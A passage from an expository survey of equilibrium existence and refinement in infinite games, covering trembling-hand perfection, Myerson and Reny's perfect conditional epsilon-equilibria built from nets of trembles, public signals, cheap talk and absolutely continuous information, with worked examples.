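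Carbonell-Nicolau (2020), in *Perfect equilibria in games of incomplete information*, extends trembles to one-shot games with private types. With a small probability, each player's intended strategy is replaced by one in which every type uses a full-support distribution over actions. An equilibrium is perfect if it is a limit of Nash equilibria of such perturbed games as this probability goes to zero. Carbonell-Nicolau proves that a perfect equilibrium exists if the type and action sets are compact, the players have absolutely continuous information, and payoffs are continuous in actions.

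The theorem also covers some discontinuous payoffs, such as those in an all-pay auction, where everyone pays their bid and a slightly higher bid can win the prize. The players' total payoff must never drop suddenly in the limit, and each player must have a safe substitute for every action, one that earns nearly as much even if the others change their actions slightly. For almost every action a player may tremble towards, the substitute must also earn at most slightly more than the original, because players cannot replace their mistakes with safer actions.

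In a finite game, a perfect equilibrium never uses a weakly dominated strategy, meaning one that some other strategy always matches and sometimes beats. *On Equilibrium Refinement for Discontinuous Games* notes that this can fail in infinite games, and it can fail even when payoffs are continuous. Suppose player 2 chooses $b$ between 0 and 1 and wants it as small as possible, while player 1 chooses $a$ in the same interval and earns $a\max(b-a,0)$. Choosing $a=0$ always earns 0, so $a=1/2$ weakly dominates it. But if player 2 trembles mostly towards a small number $\beta$, player 1's best response is close to $\beta/2$. As $\beta$ goes to zero, so does player 1's choice, and the dominated action $a=0$ is therefore part of a perfect equilibrium. Greinecker and colleagues point out that some well-behaved infinite games have no equilibrium that avoids dominated strategies.

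With discontinuous payoffs, a strategy with full support can again give the important action probability zero. Flesch and colleagues consider two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1. Each receives a payoff of 1 if both choose exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. If both choose uniformly at random, their expected payoffs are 0, and neither can gain by deviating. This profile has full support and satisfies even Simon and Stinchcombe's strong definition, although they designed it for continuous payoffs.

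Flesch and colleagues therefore look at a strategy's carrier, the collection of all sets of actions to which it gives positive probability. The uniform distribution's carrier does not include the set containing only 1, but mixing in a small tremble towards 1 adds it. No strategy on an interval can give positive probability to every single number, so they apply their condition to each carrier separately. For each carrier, some profile arbitrarily close to the equilibrium must give positive probability to at least the sets in that carrier, and some best response to that profile must also be close to the equilibrium. In the example, if each player chooses exactly 1 with positive probability, the only best response is to choose 1, so both players choose 1 in the only perfect equilibrium.

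Adding trembles towards single numbers would not always be enough. In a second example, the players get 1 if both choose numbers in the Cantor set, which is what remains of the interval after repeatedly removing the middle third of every piece. They may use only strategies that give each single number probability zero. The Cantor set has length zero, so if both players choose uniformly, they again get nothing. But some permitted strategies put all their probability on the Cantor set, and trembles towards these rule out the uniform equilibrium.

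The new definition agrees with Selten's for finite games. When action sets are compact and payoffs are continuous, a perfect equilibrium exists, and every perfect equilibrium is also perfect in Simon and Stinchcombe's weak sense. Flesch and colleagues prove the converse for two-player games in which one player has only two actions, and leave the general case open.

Their definition also applies to strategies whose probabilities add up over finitely many sets but not over infinitely many. Suppose player 2 chooses a positive whole number $n$, then pays player 1 $1/n$ if player 1 chooses "top" and receives $1/n$ from player 1 if player 1 chooses "bottom". Top is always better for player 1, and against top player 2 always wants a larger number, so there is no ordinary Nash equilibrium. With finitely additive strategies, player 2 can give each number probability zero and pay nothing on average.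 Player 1 is then indifferent, and choosing top with any probability of at least 1/2 is part of a Nash equilibrium. Only choosing top for certain is perfect, since player 2 might tremble towards some particular number. Greinecker and colleagues object to solutions that rely on finitely additive strategies like this one because no one can construct an explicit example.

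## Approximate equilibria that are rational everywhere

Full support leaves some deviations untested, and finite grids can create information that players would not have in the original game. Myerson and Reny avoid both problems by keeping the infinite game as it is and changing the finite-game test. They require players only to come within $\varepsilon$ of their best payoff, and they replace the single sequence of trembles with a large family of trembles, each covering a few actions and states. Equilibria of this kind exist in many infinite games, including some that have no exact subgame-perfect equilibrium. But as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, play may approach a distribution that no strategies can produce.

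### The conditional test

With a continuum of signals, a single private history usually has probability zero, so the test has to use sets. Let $Z$ be a set of private histories that player $i$ might have in period $t$. A profile $\sigma$ is a conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if

$$U_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}\mid Z)\ \le\ U_i(\sigma\mid Z)+\varepsilon$$

for every player $i$, every period $t$, every $Z$ with positive probability under $\sigma$, and every strategy $\sigma_i'$ that agrees with $\sigma_i$ before period $t$.

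If $Z$ contains all the player's private histories, this is the ordinary inequality for an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, so every conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is also an ordinary $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. The converse fails, as the entry game with two plant sizes showed, because the ordinary definition allows losses of up to $\varepsilon/P^\sigma(Z)$ conditional on $Z$.

In Hellman's game, approximate equilibria in the ordinary sense rely on rare types who choose the wrong action. Each such mistake loses the type 0.3, so these profiles fail the conditional test for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.3, however rare the types are.

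### Nets of trembles

A sequence of strategies can include trembles towards only countably many of the numbers in an interval, so Myerson and Reny use nets, which generalise sequences. The indices of a sequence are 1, 2, 3 and so on. In a net, one index may be neither earlier nor later than another, but there must always be an index later than both.

In their construction, an index is a pair $(n,F)$, where $n$ is a positive whole number and $F$ is a finite set of actions. The index $(n',F')$ is later than $(n,F)$ if $n'\ge n$ and $F'$ contains $F$. At each private history, the player follows $\sigma_i$ with probability $1-1/n$ and otherwise picks at random from $F$:

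$$\sigma_i^{n,F}(\cdot\mid h_t^i)=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\,\sigma_i(\cdot\mid h_t^i)+\frac1n\,\mathrm{uniform}(F).$$

(If some actions in $F$ are unavailable, the player picks from the others, and if none is available the player just follows $\sigma_i$.)

Suppose a player chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the strategy $\sigma$ is to choose 0. At the index $(10,\{0.3,0.5\})$, the player chooses 0 with probability 0.9, and 0.3 and 0.5 with probability 0.05 each. The number 0.7 has probability zero at this index, but it has positive probability at every index later than $(10,\{0.3,0.5,0.7\})$. Every other number likewise has positive probability once $F$ includes it, although no single strategy in the net gives them all positive probability. The net converges to $\sigma$ because the trembles change the probability of any event at one private history by at most $1/n$.

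Myerson and Reny call a net of strategy profiles admissible for $\sigma$ if it converges to $\sigma$ uniformly over all private histories and events, and if each available action eventually has positive probability at each private history.

### Nature's trembles and the definition

Nature's probabilities must also be perturbed, so that players need not attribute every surprising signal to a deviation. A net of perturbed probabilities $p^\alpha$ is admissible for nature's probabilities $p$ if it converges uniformly to $p$ and eventually gives almost every state positive probability after each history. "Almost every" allows the modeller to treat some states as impossible even after a surprise.

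A profile $\sigma$ is a perfect conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if there is an admissible net of pairs $(\sigma^\alpha,p^\alpha)$ such that every $\sigma^\alpha$ is a conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the game with nature's probabilities $p^\alpha$. In a 2018 talk, Myerson and Reny stated this in terms of finite sets of signals. A set of signals is negligible if it has probability zero whatever strategies the players use. There must be a negligible set such that, for any finite set of signals outside it, arbitrarily small trembles by the players and nature can give every signal in the finite set positive probability while leaving behaviour approximately optimal. Their 2015 draft applied the test only to finite collections of open events that players could observe.

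Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Supplement to “Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games”*, construct such nets for two of their problem games. When player 2 cannot tell whether a number came from nature or from player 1, nature trembles towards $F$ with probability $1/n$ and player 1 does so with probability $1/n^2$. Any number in $F$ is then about $n$ times as likely to come from nature as from player 1, so player 2 is right to assume that player 1 has not deviated.

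In the game where player 2 sees either $x$ or $x^2$, player 1's trembles make each number three times as likely as its square root. This offsets the 3-to-1 odds that player 2 sees $x^2$, so a positive signal below 1 leaves player 2 indifferent. Player 1 trembles towards an infinite set that contains the square root of each of its members, which is impossible for a finite grid with points strictly between 0 and 1.

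### What the definition guarantees

Every perfect conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is a conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. It is also subgame perfect up to $\varepsilon$, except on a negligible set of subgames. In any subgame outside that set, the net eventually gives the starting history positive probability, so the conditional test applies. Payoffs in the subgame converge along the net, and no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating in the limit. This rules out the full-support profile in which two players who want to match nature's draw both ignore it.

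Players with the same information behave as if they shared the same beliefs, because the same net of trembles is used to test everyone's behaviour. They may be wrong about who deviated, but they cannot explain the deviation in conflicting ways.

In a finite game where every state has positive probability, a profile is part of a sequential equilibrium exactly when it is a perfect conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon>0$. The limits of perfect conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibria as $\varepsilon\to0$ form the same set. Nature's trembles make no difference in these games because they become negligible relative to the original probabilities.

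If an exact equilibrium in infinite games were defined the same way, as a profile that passes for every $\varepsilon$, the signalling game in which the sender wants to choose a number near 0 would have none. Myerson and Reny therefore keep $\varepsilon$ positive. The supplement extends the definitions to games with perfect recall in which players may not know what period it is.

### Regular projective games

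Myerson and Reny prove existence for games with finitely many players and periods that meet five conditions. They call these regular projective games.

| Condition | Something it excludes |
|---|---|
| Actions and states are lists of finitely many coordinates, $A_t^i=\prod_j A_{tj}^i$, and the available actions do not depend on earlier play. | a spending limit that depends on past spending |
| Each player's information is a list of coordinates of earlier states and actions, $h_t^i=(a_m)_{m\in M_t^i}$, all of which the player sees exactly. | Ann seeing only the product of her number and Bob's |
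| Each coordinate comes from a compact metric space, such as a closed and bounded interval. | Gaussian noise on the whole real line |
| Each payoff $u_i$ is a continuous function of the complete play. | an auction that a slightly higher bid can win |
| Nature's draws have a suitable density. | the linked messages in Hellman's game |

The condition on nature takes the form

$$p_t(C\mid h)=\int_C f_t(x\mid h)\,\rho_{t1}(dx_1)\cdots\rho_{tJ}(dx_J),$$

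where $C$ is a set of states and $h$ is everything that happened before period $t$. Each $\rho_{tj}$ is a fixed distribution with full support, and the density $f_t$ is continuous. The pairs $(x,h)$ at which $f_t$ is positive must also form a closed set, so the density cannot fade gradually to zero. For example, two types with joint density $\theta_1+\theta_2$ on the unit square violate this condition because the density is zero at $(0,0)$ but positive everywhere else. Myerson and Reny call the requirement restrictive. Without it, the relative likelihood of two states can grow without bound, which their proof cannot handle.

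Every finite multi-stage game qualifies. So do Bayesian games, signalling games and finite-horizon games with observed actions if their sets are compact, their payoffs are continuous, and nature moves only at the start with a continuous, positive density. Finite-horizon stochastic games qualify if their sets are compact, their payoffs are continuous, and their transitions have continuous, positive densities.

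Players may also observe states and actions with noise, since one can treat the noisy reading as part of the state. The readings must have a bounded range and a continuous, positive density. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian pursuit games are therefore excluded unless one truncates the noise and bounds the controls.

By the theorem, every regular projective game has a perfect conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with full support for every $\varepsilon>0$. This class includes the signalling game without a sequentially rational equilibrium and the four-player game without a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Ann and Bob's game is outside the class but still has perfect conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibria. For example, Ann can choose a very small positive number and copy Bob, who tosses a coin.

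A general existence theorem must restrict nature in some way, because Simon and Tomkowicz's game has no measurable $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for small $\varepsilon$, and therefore no conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. Myerson and Reny's condition resembles Milgrom and Weber's absolutely continuous information, but allows several players to see the same coordinate of the state. For instance, two firms may both observe a price that nature draws from an interval. Milgrom and Weber's condition rules this out because the firms' signals are always equal.

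### How the proof works

Myerson and Reny divide the range of each coordinate into finitely many small cells. Within any combination of cells, payoffs multiplied by nature's density must vary by less than a small number $\gamma$, which is possible because of continuity and compactness. The density must also be either positive everywhere or zero everywhere in the combination, which is possible because of the closed-set condition on the density.

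Myerson and Reny then define a finite game in which players see only which cell each coordinate falls in. A player chooses a cell, and a fixed distribution picks the exact action within it. With a small probability $\lambda$, the action's coordinate comes from the whole range instead of the chosen cell, so every cell of actions has positive probability. They also move nature's density from the probabilities into the payoffs, so the exact position of a coordinate within its cell is independent of everything else.

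If each player in each period is a separate agent, this finite game has a Nash equilibrium. Every cell that players could reach has positive probability, so the equilibrium is optimal wherever a player might have to act. It is also a full-support strategy profile in the original game.

To test it there, Myerson and Reny let each coordinate move, with probability $1/n$, to a nearby point of a finite set $F$ in the same cell. Players respond only to cells, and these trembles leave the probabilities of cells unchanged. A player who sees the exact number learns nothing useful beyond its cell, apart from small differences in payoffs. The most that player can gain by deviating, given any set of signals with positive probability, is

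$$\frac{2\gamma+\big(1-(1-\lambda)^{TJ}\big)m}{\kappa},$$

where $T$ is the number of periods, $J$ the number of coordinates, $m$ the largest difference between any player's payoffs, and $\kappa$ a positive lower bound on nature's rescaled density. Making $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ small enough brings this below $\varepsilon$. With $T=2$, $J=1$, $m=1$ and $\kappa=1/2$, for example, setting both to 0.001 limits the gain to about 0.008.

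The product signal in Ann and Bob's game shows why players have to observe coordinates directly. The cell nearest zero would contain both 0, from which Ann learns nothing, and small positive numbers that reveal Bob's choice. What she knows would therefore vary within the cell, however small it is.

### Limits that no strategies produce

As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, one can always find a limit for the distribution of outcomes, even if the strategies have none. Myerson and Reny define a perfect conditional equilibrium distribution $\mu$ by

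$$\mu(C)=\lim_\alpha P^{\sigma^\alpha}(C)\qquad\text{for every event } C,$$

where each $\sigma^\alpha$ is a perfect conditional $\varepsilon_\alpha$-equilibrium and $\varepsilon_\alpha\to0$. The limit exists because each event's probability lies between 0 and 1. Tychonoff's theorem, which states that any product of compact sets is compact, then provides a part of the net along which all these probabilities converge at once.

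In the signalling game, it is a perfect conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for a sender of type $t$ to choose $\varepsilon t/2$ and for the receiver to match the sign of that number. Under $\mu$, the positive numbers up to $1/k$ then have total probability 1/2, however large $k$ is.

These probabilities are finitely additive, meaning that the probability of a union of finitely many disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, so the rule also holds for an infinite sequence of disjoint events. $\mu$ violates countable additivity. The positive numbers up to 1 can be divided into the intervals from 1/2 to 1, from 1/3 to 1/2, and so on, each including only its upper end. Each interval has probability 0 under $\mu$, but together they have probability 1/2.

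When the set of outcomes is compact, some ordinary distribution gives every continuous function the same average as $\mu$. The two distributions therefore give the same expected payoffs if payoffs are continuous, as in regular projective games. In this game, the ordinary distribution is the entangled weak limit described earlier, so no strategies can produce it either.

*Dynamic Games with Noisy Informational Asymmetries* (Fabbri and Moroni, 2024) makes the same point about Myerson and Reny's limits in general. Players could sometimes produce the limit distribution with a correlation device, but Myerson and Reny do not know whether this is always possible. They also warn that adding public coin tosses or extra messages to a game can create equilibria that are not even approximate equilibria of the original game.

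Greinecker and colleagues object to these limits, as they do to finitely additive strategies, because no one can construct an explicit example. They point out that whether such probabilities exist at all depends on a strong form of the axiom of choice. A weaker form, which suffices for most ordinary analysis, is consistent with all finitely additive probabilities of the relevant kind being countably additive.

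*All Games* holds, by contrast, that the right kind of probability depends on its use and that finite additivity is better for games with infinite action sets. It uses finitely additive methods to give simple proofs of existence theorems for ordinary probabilities and to obtain some new results.

The objection to finite additivity applies only to the limits, because the approximate equilibria are ordinary strategies with ordinary probabilities. An analyst who is content with a small $\varepsilon$ never needs the limit. But there may then be no single profile that counts as the game's solution, and different values of $\varepsilon$ may require different behaviour at the same private history.

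### Beliefs after single signals

The definition does not mention beliefs, but one can recover them from the net. A belief system is finitely consistent if

$$\beta_i(C\mid Z)=\lim_\alpha P^{\sigma^\alpha,p^\alpha}(C\mid Z)$$

for every event $C$ in the past and every set $Z$ of private histories that could have positive probability under some strategies. Every perfect conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium has finitely consistent beliefs under which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

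These beliefs average correctly if one divides $Z$ into finitely many parts:

$$\beta_i(C\mid Z)=\sum_{k=1}^m \beta_i(Z_k\mid Z)\,\beta_i(C\mid Z_k).$$

Beliefs may still fail to average correctly over a continuum of single signals, as in the game where a number comes from either nature or player 1. Letting nature tremble does not prevent this if it trembles much more rarely than player 1. Myerson and Reny concede that this failure makes beliefs a less useful tool in infinite games.

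Finitely consistent beliefs can also support behaviour that the equilibrium test rejects. In an example from Myerson and Reny's supplement, nature draws $\theta$ from $(0,1)$. Player 1 sees $\theta$ and chooses "in" or "out". If player 1 chooses "out", both players get 0. If player 1 chooses "in", player 2 chooses $y\in[0,1)$ without seeing $\theta$. Player 1 then gets 1 if $y\ge\theta$ and $-1$ otherwise. Player 2 gets the same payoff as player 1, except that player 2 gets 0 if $y=0$.

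Under any ordinary belief about $\theta$, player 2 can win with near certainty by choosing $y$ close enough to 1, so player 1 should choose "in". But a finitely additive belief can assign probability 1 to $\theta > 1-\delta$ for every $\delta>0$. Every available $y$ is then too low, so player 2 chooses 0 and player 1 stays out. These beliefs are finitely consistent, and neither player can gain by deviating. But the profile is not a perfect conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium when $\varepsilon$ is small, because every perturbed game in the net has ordinary probabilities, under which player 2 should choose $y$ close to 1.

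### Odd equilibria from nature's trembles

Nature's trembles can link events that the modeller meant to be independent. In the earlier game, player 1 sees $\theta_1$ and chooses $x=\pm1$, then player 2 sees only $x$ and chooses $y=\pm1$. Player 1's payoff is $xy$ and player 2's is $\theta_2y$. Player 2 should choose 1 because $\theta_2$ has a mean of 1 and is independent of $\theta_1$, so player 1 should also choose 1.

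But suppose player 1 chooses −1 unless $\theta_1$ is exactly −1, and player 2 always chooses $y=-x$. To support this profile, let nature replace both numbers with −1 with probability $1/n$, and let player 1 choose $x=1$ by mistake with probability $1/n^2$. After $x=1$, player 2's expectation of $\theta_2$ is approximately

$$\frac{\frac1n(-1)+\frac1{n^2}(1)}{\frac1n+\frac1{n^2}}=-\frac{n-1}{n+1},$$

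which tends to −1. Player 2 should therefore reply with −1. After $x=-1$, the expectation of $\theta_2$ stays close to 1, so the right reply is 1. Player 1 gets −1 from either choice and has no reason to change. With still rarer trembles towards other states, the profile is a perfect conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon>0$, even though it gives player 1 a payoff of −1 instead of 1.

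Drawing $\theta_2$ after $\theta_1$ would solve the problem in this game, because the model would then have to specify the distribution of $\theta_2$ for every value of $\theta_1$. But Myerson and Reny note that one could add two more players in the same situation with the roles of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ reversed, in which case each number would have to be drawn after the other.

Their own solution is to restrict nature's trembles to what they call a canonical net. Nature first draws a provisional state from its original distribution. Then, separately for each coordinate, with probability $1/n$, nature replaces the value with one from a finite set $F$ that is within distance $1/n$ of it, if there is one. The modeller may also divide the range of a coordinate into parts and forbid moves between them.

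With these restricted trembles, $\theta_1=-1$ contains no information about $\theta_2$, whose mean stays within $1/n^2$ of 1. Player 2 would lose about 2 by replying to $x=1$ with −1, so the odd equilibrium disappears for any $\varepsilon$ below 2.

Independent trembles are not always enough, which is why the moves must also be small. In Myerson and Reny's second example, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ lie between 0 and 1. With probability 1/2 they are independent and uniform, and with probability 1/2 they are equal and uniform. The players see and choose the same things as before, and player 1's payoff is again $xy$, but player 2's is now $y(1/3+\theta_2-\theta_1)$. For almost every $\theta_1$,

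$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_2-\theta_1\mid\theta_1]=\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12-\theta_1\right)\ \ge\ -\tfrac14,$$

so player 2 should always choose 1, and player 1 should too.

Now suppose nature occasionally replaces $\theta_1$ with 1 and leaves $\theta_2$ alone. Given this tremble, the expected difference $\theta_2-\theta_1$ is −1/2, and player 2 should choose −1. This supports a profile in which player 1 chooses 1 only when $\theta_1=1$, and player 2 again chooses $y=-x$. Under a canonical net, $\theta_1$ can move to 1 only from a value already close to 1. There is then about a 1/2 chance that $\theta_2$ is also close to 1, so the expected difference is about −1/4. Player 2 would lose about 1/6 by choosing −1, so the profile fails for any $\varepsilon$ smaller than that.

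The choice of coordinates matters here. One could instead describe nature as tossing a coin and drawing two independent numbers, with the coin determining whether $\theta_2$ equals the first number or the second. Independent trembles of these three coordinates would preserve the connection between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ even if the first number changed by a large amount.

Since ordinary probability theory does not determine such beliefs, Myerson and Reny propose including the net of nature's trembles in the description of the game, to specify what players commonly understand about events of probability zero. Their existence theorem covers this stricter version, since every regular projective game has a full-support perfect conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium that passes the test with a canonical net.

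Full conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, which does not perturb nature, also removes both odd equilibria, but it may not be subgame perfect. Myerson and Reny favour nets as the general solution and suggest that both approaches may be worth considering in applications.

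## Conditions under which exact equilibria exist

Many infinite games have approximate equilibria, but in the limit players may need to coordinate on details that have disappeared. Two ways to obtain an exact equilibrium are to give the players something else to coordinate on and to restrict their information so that they could never have coordinated on such fine details.

### Public random signals

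Harris lets nature draw a signal uniformly between 0 and 1 before each period and show it to everyone. The signals are independent and do not affect payoffs. In the four-player game without a subgame-perfect equilibrium, players 3 and 4 need the signal only if player 1 chooses $a=0$, which leaves them indifferent between L and R. Suppose that after $a=0$ they both choose L if the signal is below 1/2 and R otherwise, and that after any other $a$ they follow its sign. Suppose also that player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 tosses a fair coin. Player 2 then expects 0 from either choice, while player 1 gets 0 and would get $-a^2$ by choosing any other $a$. This is an exact equilibrium, with the same distribution of play as the limit of the approximate equilibria.

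Harris proves that adding public signals restores the existence of subgame-perfect equilibrium in a large class of games where players see all earlier moves. The action sets must be compact, and both they and nature's probabilities must vary continuously with past play. Payoffs must be bounded and continuous, and the horizon may be infinite.

The proof first works backwards to find which distributions of play can follow each history in equilibrium. The public signal makes the set of these distributions convex, because players can use it to choose randomly among equilibria. A theorem by Leo Simon and William Zame then applies. If every action profile leads to a convex set of possible payoffs, and these sets vary suitably with the actions, one can choose a payoff from each set so that the resulting one-period game has an equilibrium. Harris then works forwards to construct the strategies, answering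 each deviation with the continuation that is worst for the deviator.

Finite grids are also more reliable approximations in this class than in games with hidden moves. As the grid becomes finer, any limit of subgame-perfect equilibrium play, or of subgame-perfect $\varepsilon$-equilibrium play, is equilibrium play in the game with public signals.

In two-player zero-sum games of this kind, the signals are unnecessary. All equilibria from a given point onwards have the same payoffs, so it does not matter which one the players expect.

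Harris concedes that public signals are an extraneous element in a game that is meant to be non-cooperative. They can also create new equilibria. Suppose two friends simultaneously choose between two cafés. They get 2 and 1 if both choose the first, 1 and 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. With a public coin toss, each can expect 3/2. Without one, the equilibrium payoffs are 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 2/3 each. Because the game is finite, limits of its approximate equilibria are exact equilibria, so even an approximate equilibrium cannot give the friends close to 3/2 each.

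Harris replies that players have to coordinate on some equilibrium anyway, and a signal only lets them coordinate on a random one. This is a good answer if the players share some irrelevant observation, such as the weather, but it is less convincing if the modeller wants to know what they would do without one.

### Cheap talk

In the earlier signalling game, the sender itself can provide the missing coordination by choosing exactly 0 and announcing its type. The receiver is indifferent after 0, so matching the announcement is a best response. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they do not directly affect anyone's payoff.

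Iorio and Manelli show in *Sequential Equilibria and Cheap Talk in Infinite Signaling Games. Part 1* that when a sequence of signalling games approaches a limit game, some subsequence of equilibrium outcomes converges to a distribution. That distribution is an equilibrium outcome of the limit game if some strategies in that game can produce it. Manelli then proves in *Cheap talk and sequential equilibria in signaling games* (1996) that such strategies always exist when cheap-talk messages are added to the limit game. Limits of sequential equilibrium outcomes in finite approximating games are therefore sequential equilibrium outcomes of the infinite game with these messages.

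Messages can also create new equilibria. Suppose the sender can only choose 0, and both players want the receiver's action to match the sender's type. With messages, the receiver can match the type every time instead of half the time.

This cannot happen if the sender's set of signals has no isolated points, meaning that every signal has others arbitrarily close to it. Manelli shows that a sequential $\varepsilon$-equilibrium without messages can then approximate any cheap-talk equilibrium outcome. The sender can replace a message with a tiny change in the signal, such as choosing a slightly positive number instead of saying "my type is 1". Iorio and Manelli report the same result for games with sufficiently many signals in *Sequential Equilibria and Cheap Talk in Infinite Signaling Games. Part 2*. This result is a strong answer to the objection about new equilibria, but it covers only signalling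 games.

### States that vary enough at random

If the game has a random state that everyone observes, players can use it to coordinate. He and Sun (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information*, prove that subgame-perfect equilibria exist in such games without any added signal, under the following conditions. All players see past states and actions, and in each period nature draws the new state $s$ from a distribution with density $\varphi(h,s)$ relative to a fixed distribution $\lambda$, where $h$ is the history of past states and actions. The distribution $\lambda$ must be atomless, meaning it gives each single state probability zero. The density must vary continuously with past actions and stay below some integrable function of $s$.

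Let $E(h,a,s)$ be the set of possible equilibrium payoffs from the next period onwards, given the history $h$, the current actions $a$ and the new state $s$. Before the players know $s$, their possible expected payoffs are

$$\left\{\int e(s)\,\varphi(h,s)\,\lambda(ds):\ e(s)\in E(h,a,s)\text{ for every }s\right\}.$$

This set is convex even if the individual sets $E(h,a,s)$ are not, by a theorem of Aleksei Lyapunov. For example, suppose the continuation payoffs can be 0 or 1. If players expect 1 when $s$ falls in a set of probability 0.37 and 0 otherwise, their expected payoff is 0.37. Because $\lambda$ has no atoms, a set of any probability exists, so the state can replace Harris's signal.

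The state can also affect payoffs directly. He and Sun apply the theorem to firms that choose their outputs each period after observing a demand shock. Prices depend on past as well as current output, because what consumers bought earlier affects what they want now. An equilibrium exists if the shock has a bounded density that varies continuously with past outputs. The theorem requires payoffs to be continuous in actions but not in the shock, so prices and costs may jump as the shock varies. It also requires continuity at infinity, which discounting ensures here.

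If everything varies continuously, including with respect to the state, an exact equilibrium exists when nature's distribution has no atoms after any history. Harris's independent public signals satisfy this condition, so his setting is a special case. If the players move one at a time and there are no chance moves, He and Sun do not need a random state. Harris had stated a similar result without excluding chance moves, but Luttmer and Mariotti later found a five-stage counterexample in which nature's distribution can have atoms.

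Equilibria in which players coordinate on a demand shock are equilibria of the original game, because the shock is part of that game. But if a modeller adds an irrelevant shock just to satisfy the theorem's conditions, the earlier objection applies again.

### Moving the density into the payoffs

Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber took the other approach in 1985, for games in which each player receives a private type and moves once. Let $t_0$ be a payoff-relevant state that nobody sees, let $t_1,\dots,t_n$ be the players' types, and let $P$ be their joint distribution, with marginals $P_0,\dots,P_n$. The players have absolutely continuous information if there is a density $f$ such that

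$$P(dt)=f(t)\,P_0(dt_0)\,P_1(dt_1)\cdots P_n(dt_n).$$

Any event that would have probability zero if the types were independent must also have probability zero under $P$. Two normally distributed signals with a correlation of 0.99 satisfy this condition. It fails when two players see the same uniform number, because independent draws would be equal with probability zero.

The density lets one treat correlated types as independent. Define player $j$'s distributional strategy as $m_j(dt_j,da_j)=\sigma_j(da_j\mid t_j)\,P_j(dt_j)$, the joint distribution of the player's type and action. Player $i$'s expected payoff is then

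$$\begin{aligned}U_i(\sigma)&=\int u_i(a,t)\prod_j\sigma_j(da_j\mid t_j)\,P(dt)\\&=\int \big[u_i(a,t)\,f(t)\big]\,P_0(dt_0)\prod_j m_j(dt_j,da_j).\end{aligned}$$

The second line describes a game with independent types and payoffs $u_if$. For example, suppose two players each see "high" or "low" with probability 1/2, and their signals agree 80 per cent of the time. One can replace the signals with two independent fair coin tosses and multiply all payoffs by 1.6 when the tosses agree and by 0.4 when they differ.

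This is enough for a fixed-point argument. Payoffs are linear in each player's distributional strategy. If every $m_j$ converges weakly, so does their product, and the expected payoffs converge. The new payoffs need to be continuous only in actions, because the distribution of types stays fixed along the sequence. With compact action sets and continuous payoffs, a Nash equilibrium therefore exists. Milgrom and Weber assumed that the types form a complete, separable metric space, but Erik Balder showed in 1988 that the result holds without any such structure.

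The condition prevents entanglement because fine details of one player's type reveal almost nothing about fine details of another's. In the earlier example, both players see a number and choose left or right according to its $n$th binary digit. If each instead sees the number with an independent error of up to 0.01, they will nearly always agree on the first digit but only about half the time on the twentieth. As $n$ grows, their choices become independent, and players who toss separate coins can reproduce the limit.

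### Different priors and nested information

Kojevnikov and Song extend the method to players whose beliefs do not come from a common prior. Let $\eta_i(\cdot\mid t_i)$ be the belief of player $i$'s type $t_i$ about the state and the other players' types. They require a product distribution $\nu=\nu_0\times\dots\times\nu_n$ such that every type of every player has a belief with a density $f_i$ relative to the other components, $\nu_{-i}$:

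$$\eta_i(dt_{-i}\mid t_i)=f_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,\nu_{-i}(dt_{-i}).$$

One can then analyse a surrogate game in which $\nu$ is the common prior and player $i$'s payoff is $u_if_i$. A Bayesian equilibrium of the original game exists if and only if the surrogate game has a Nash equilibrium for some suitable $\nu$. Without a common prior, the players may disagree about which types have probability zero, so Kojevnikov and Song require every type to play optimally, not just almost every type.

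In one of their examples, player $i$ believes that the other player's type is normal with mean $rt_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, where $0<r<1$. These beliefs can come from a common prior only if $\sigma_1^2=\sigma_2^2$. But they all have densities relative to a standard normal distribution, so the method applies even when the variances differ. It does not apply when two players see the same continuously distributed signal. After seeing $w$, each is certain that the other saw $w$ too, so $\nu$ would have to give every possible $w$ positive probability, which is impossible because there are uncountably many.

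Shared signals are easier to handle when information is nested, meaning that the players can be ranked so that each knows everything the players below know. Jacobovic and Solan (2024), in *Bayesian games with nested information*, prove that such games have an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon>0$ if the action sets are compact and payoffs are continuous in actions. If there are also finitely many actions and possible payoffs, almost every type can come within $\varepsilon$ of its best payoff. This is impossible in Hellman's game, which does not have nested information.

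The proof uses the fact that beliefs about beliefs soon add nothing new. With two players, the better-informed player already knows what the other believes. Jacobovic and Solan round the better-informed player's belief about the payoffs to the nearest member of a finite list. They then round in the same way the other player's belief about the payoffs and about the better-informed player's rounded belief. The resulting game has finitely many types, and its exact equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

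Nested information neither implies absolutely continuous information nor follows from it. If everyone sees the same uniform number, the information is nested but not absolutely continuous, whereas two imperfectly correlated normal signals give absolutely continuous information that is not nested. Jacobovic and Solan do not obtain exact equilibria, although Stinchcombe and White had obtained them for two players with nested information and for any number of players with identical information.

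### Noisy signals in dynamic games

In a dynamic game, actions affect what players later observe, so it is not enough to restrict the initial distribution of types. Fabbri and Moroni introduce sequential absolute continuity, which restricts the distribution of signals after every sequence of past actions. Let $\mu^t(\cdot\mid a^{t-1})$ be the joint distribution of the players' signals up to period $t$, given the actions $a^{t-1}$ so far. This distribution must have a density relative to the product of its marginals, one for each player's record of signals. It must also be bounded and continuous in past actions, as measured by the norm

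$$\lVert\xi\rVert_{SV}=\sup\sum_j\big|\xi(Y_j\mid z_j)\big|.$$

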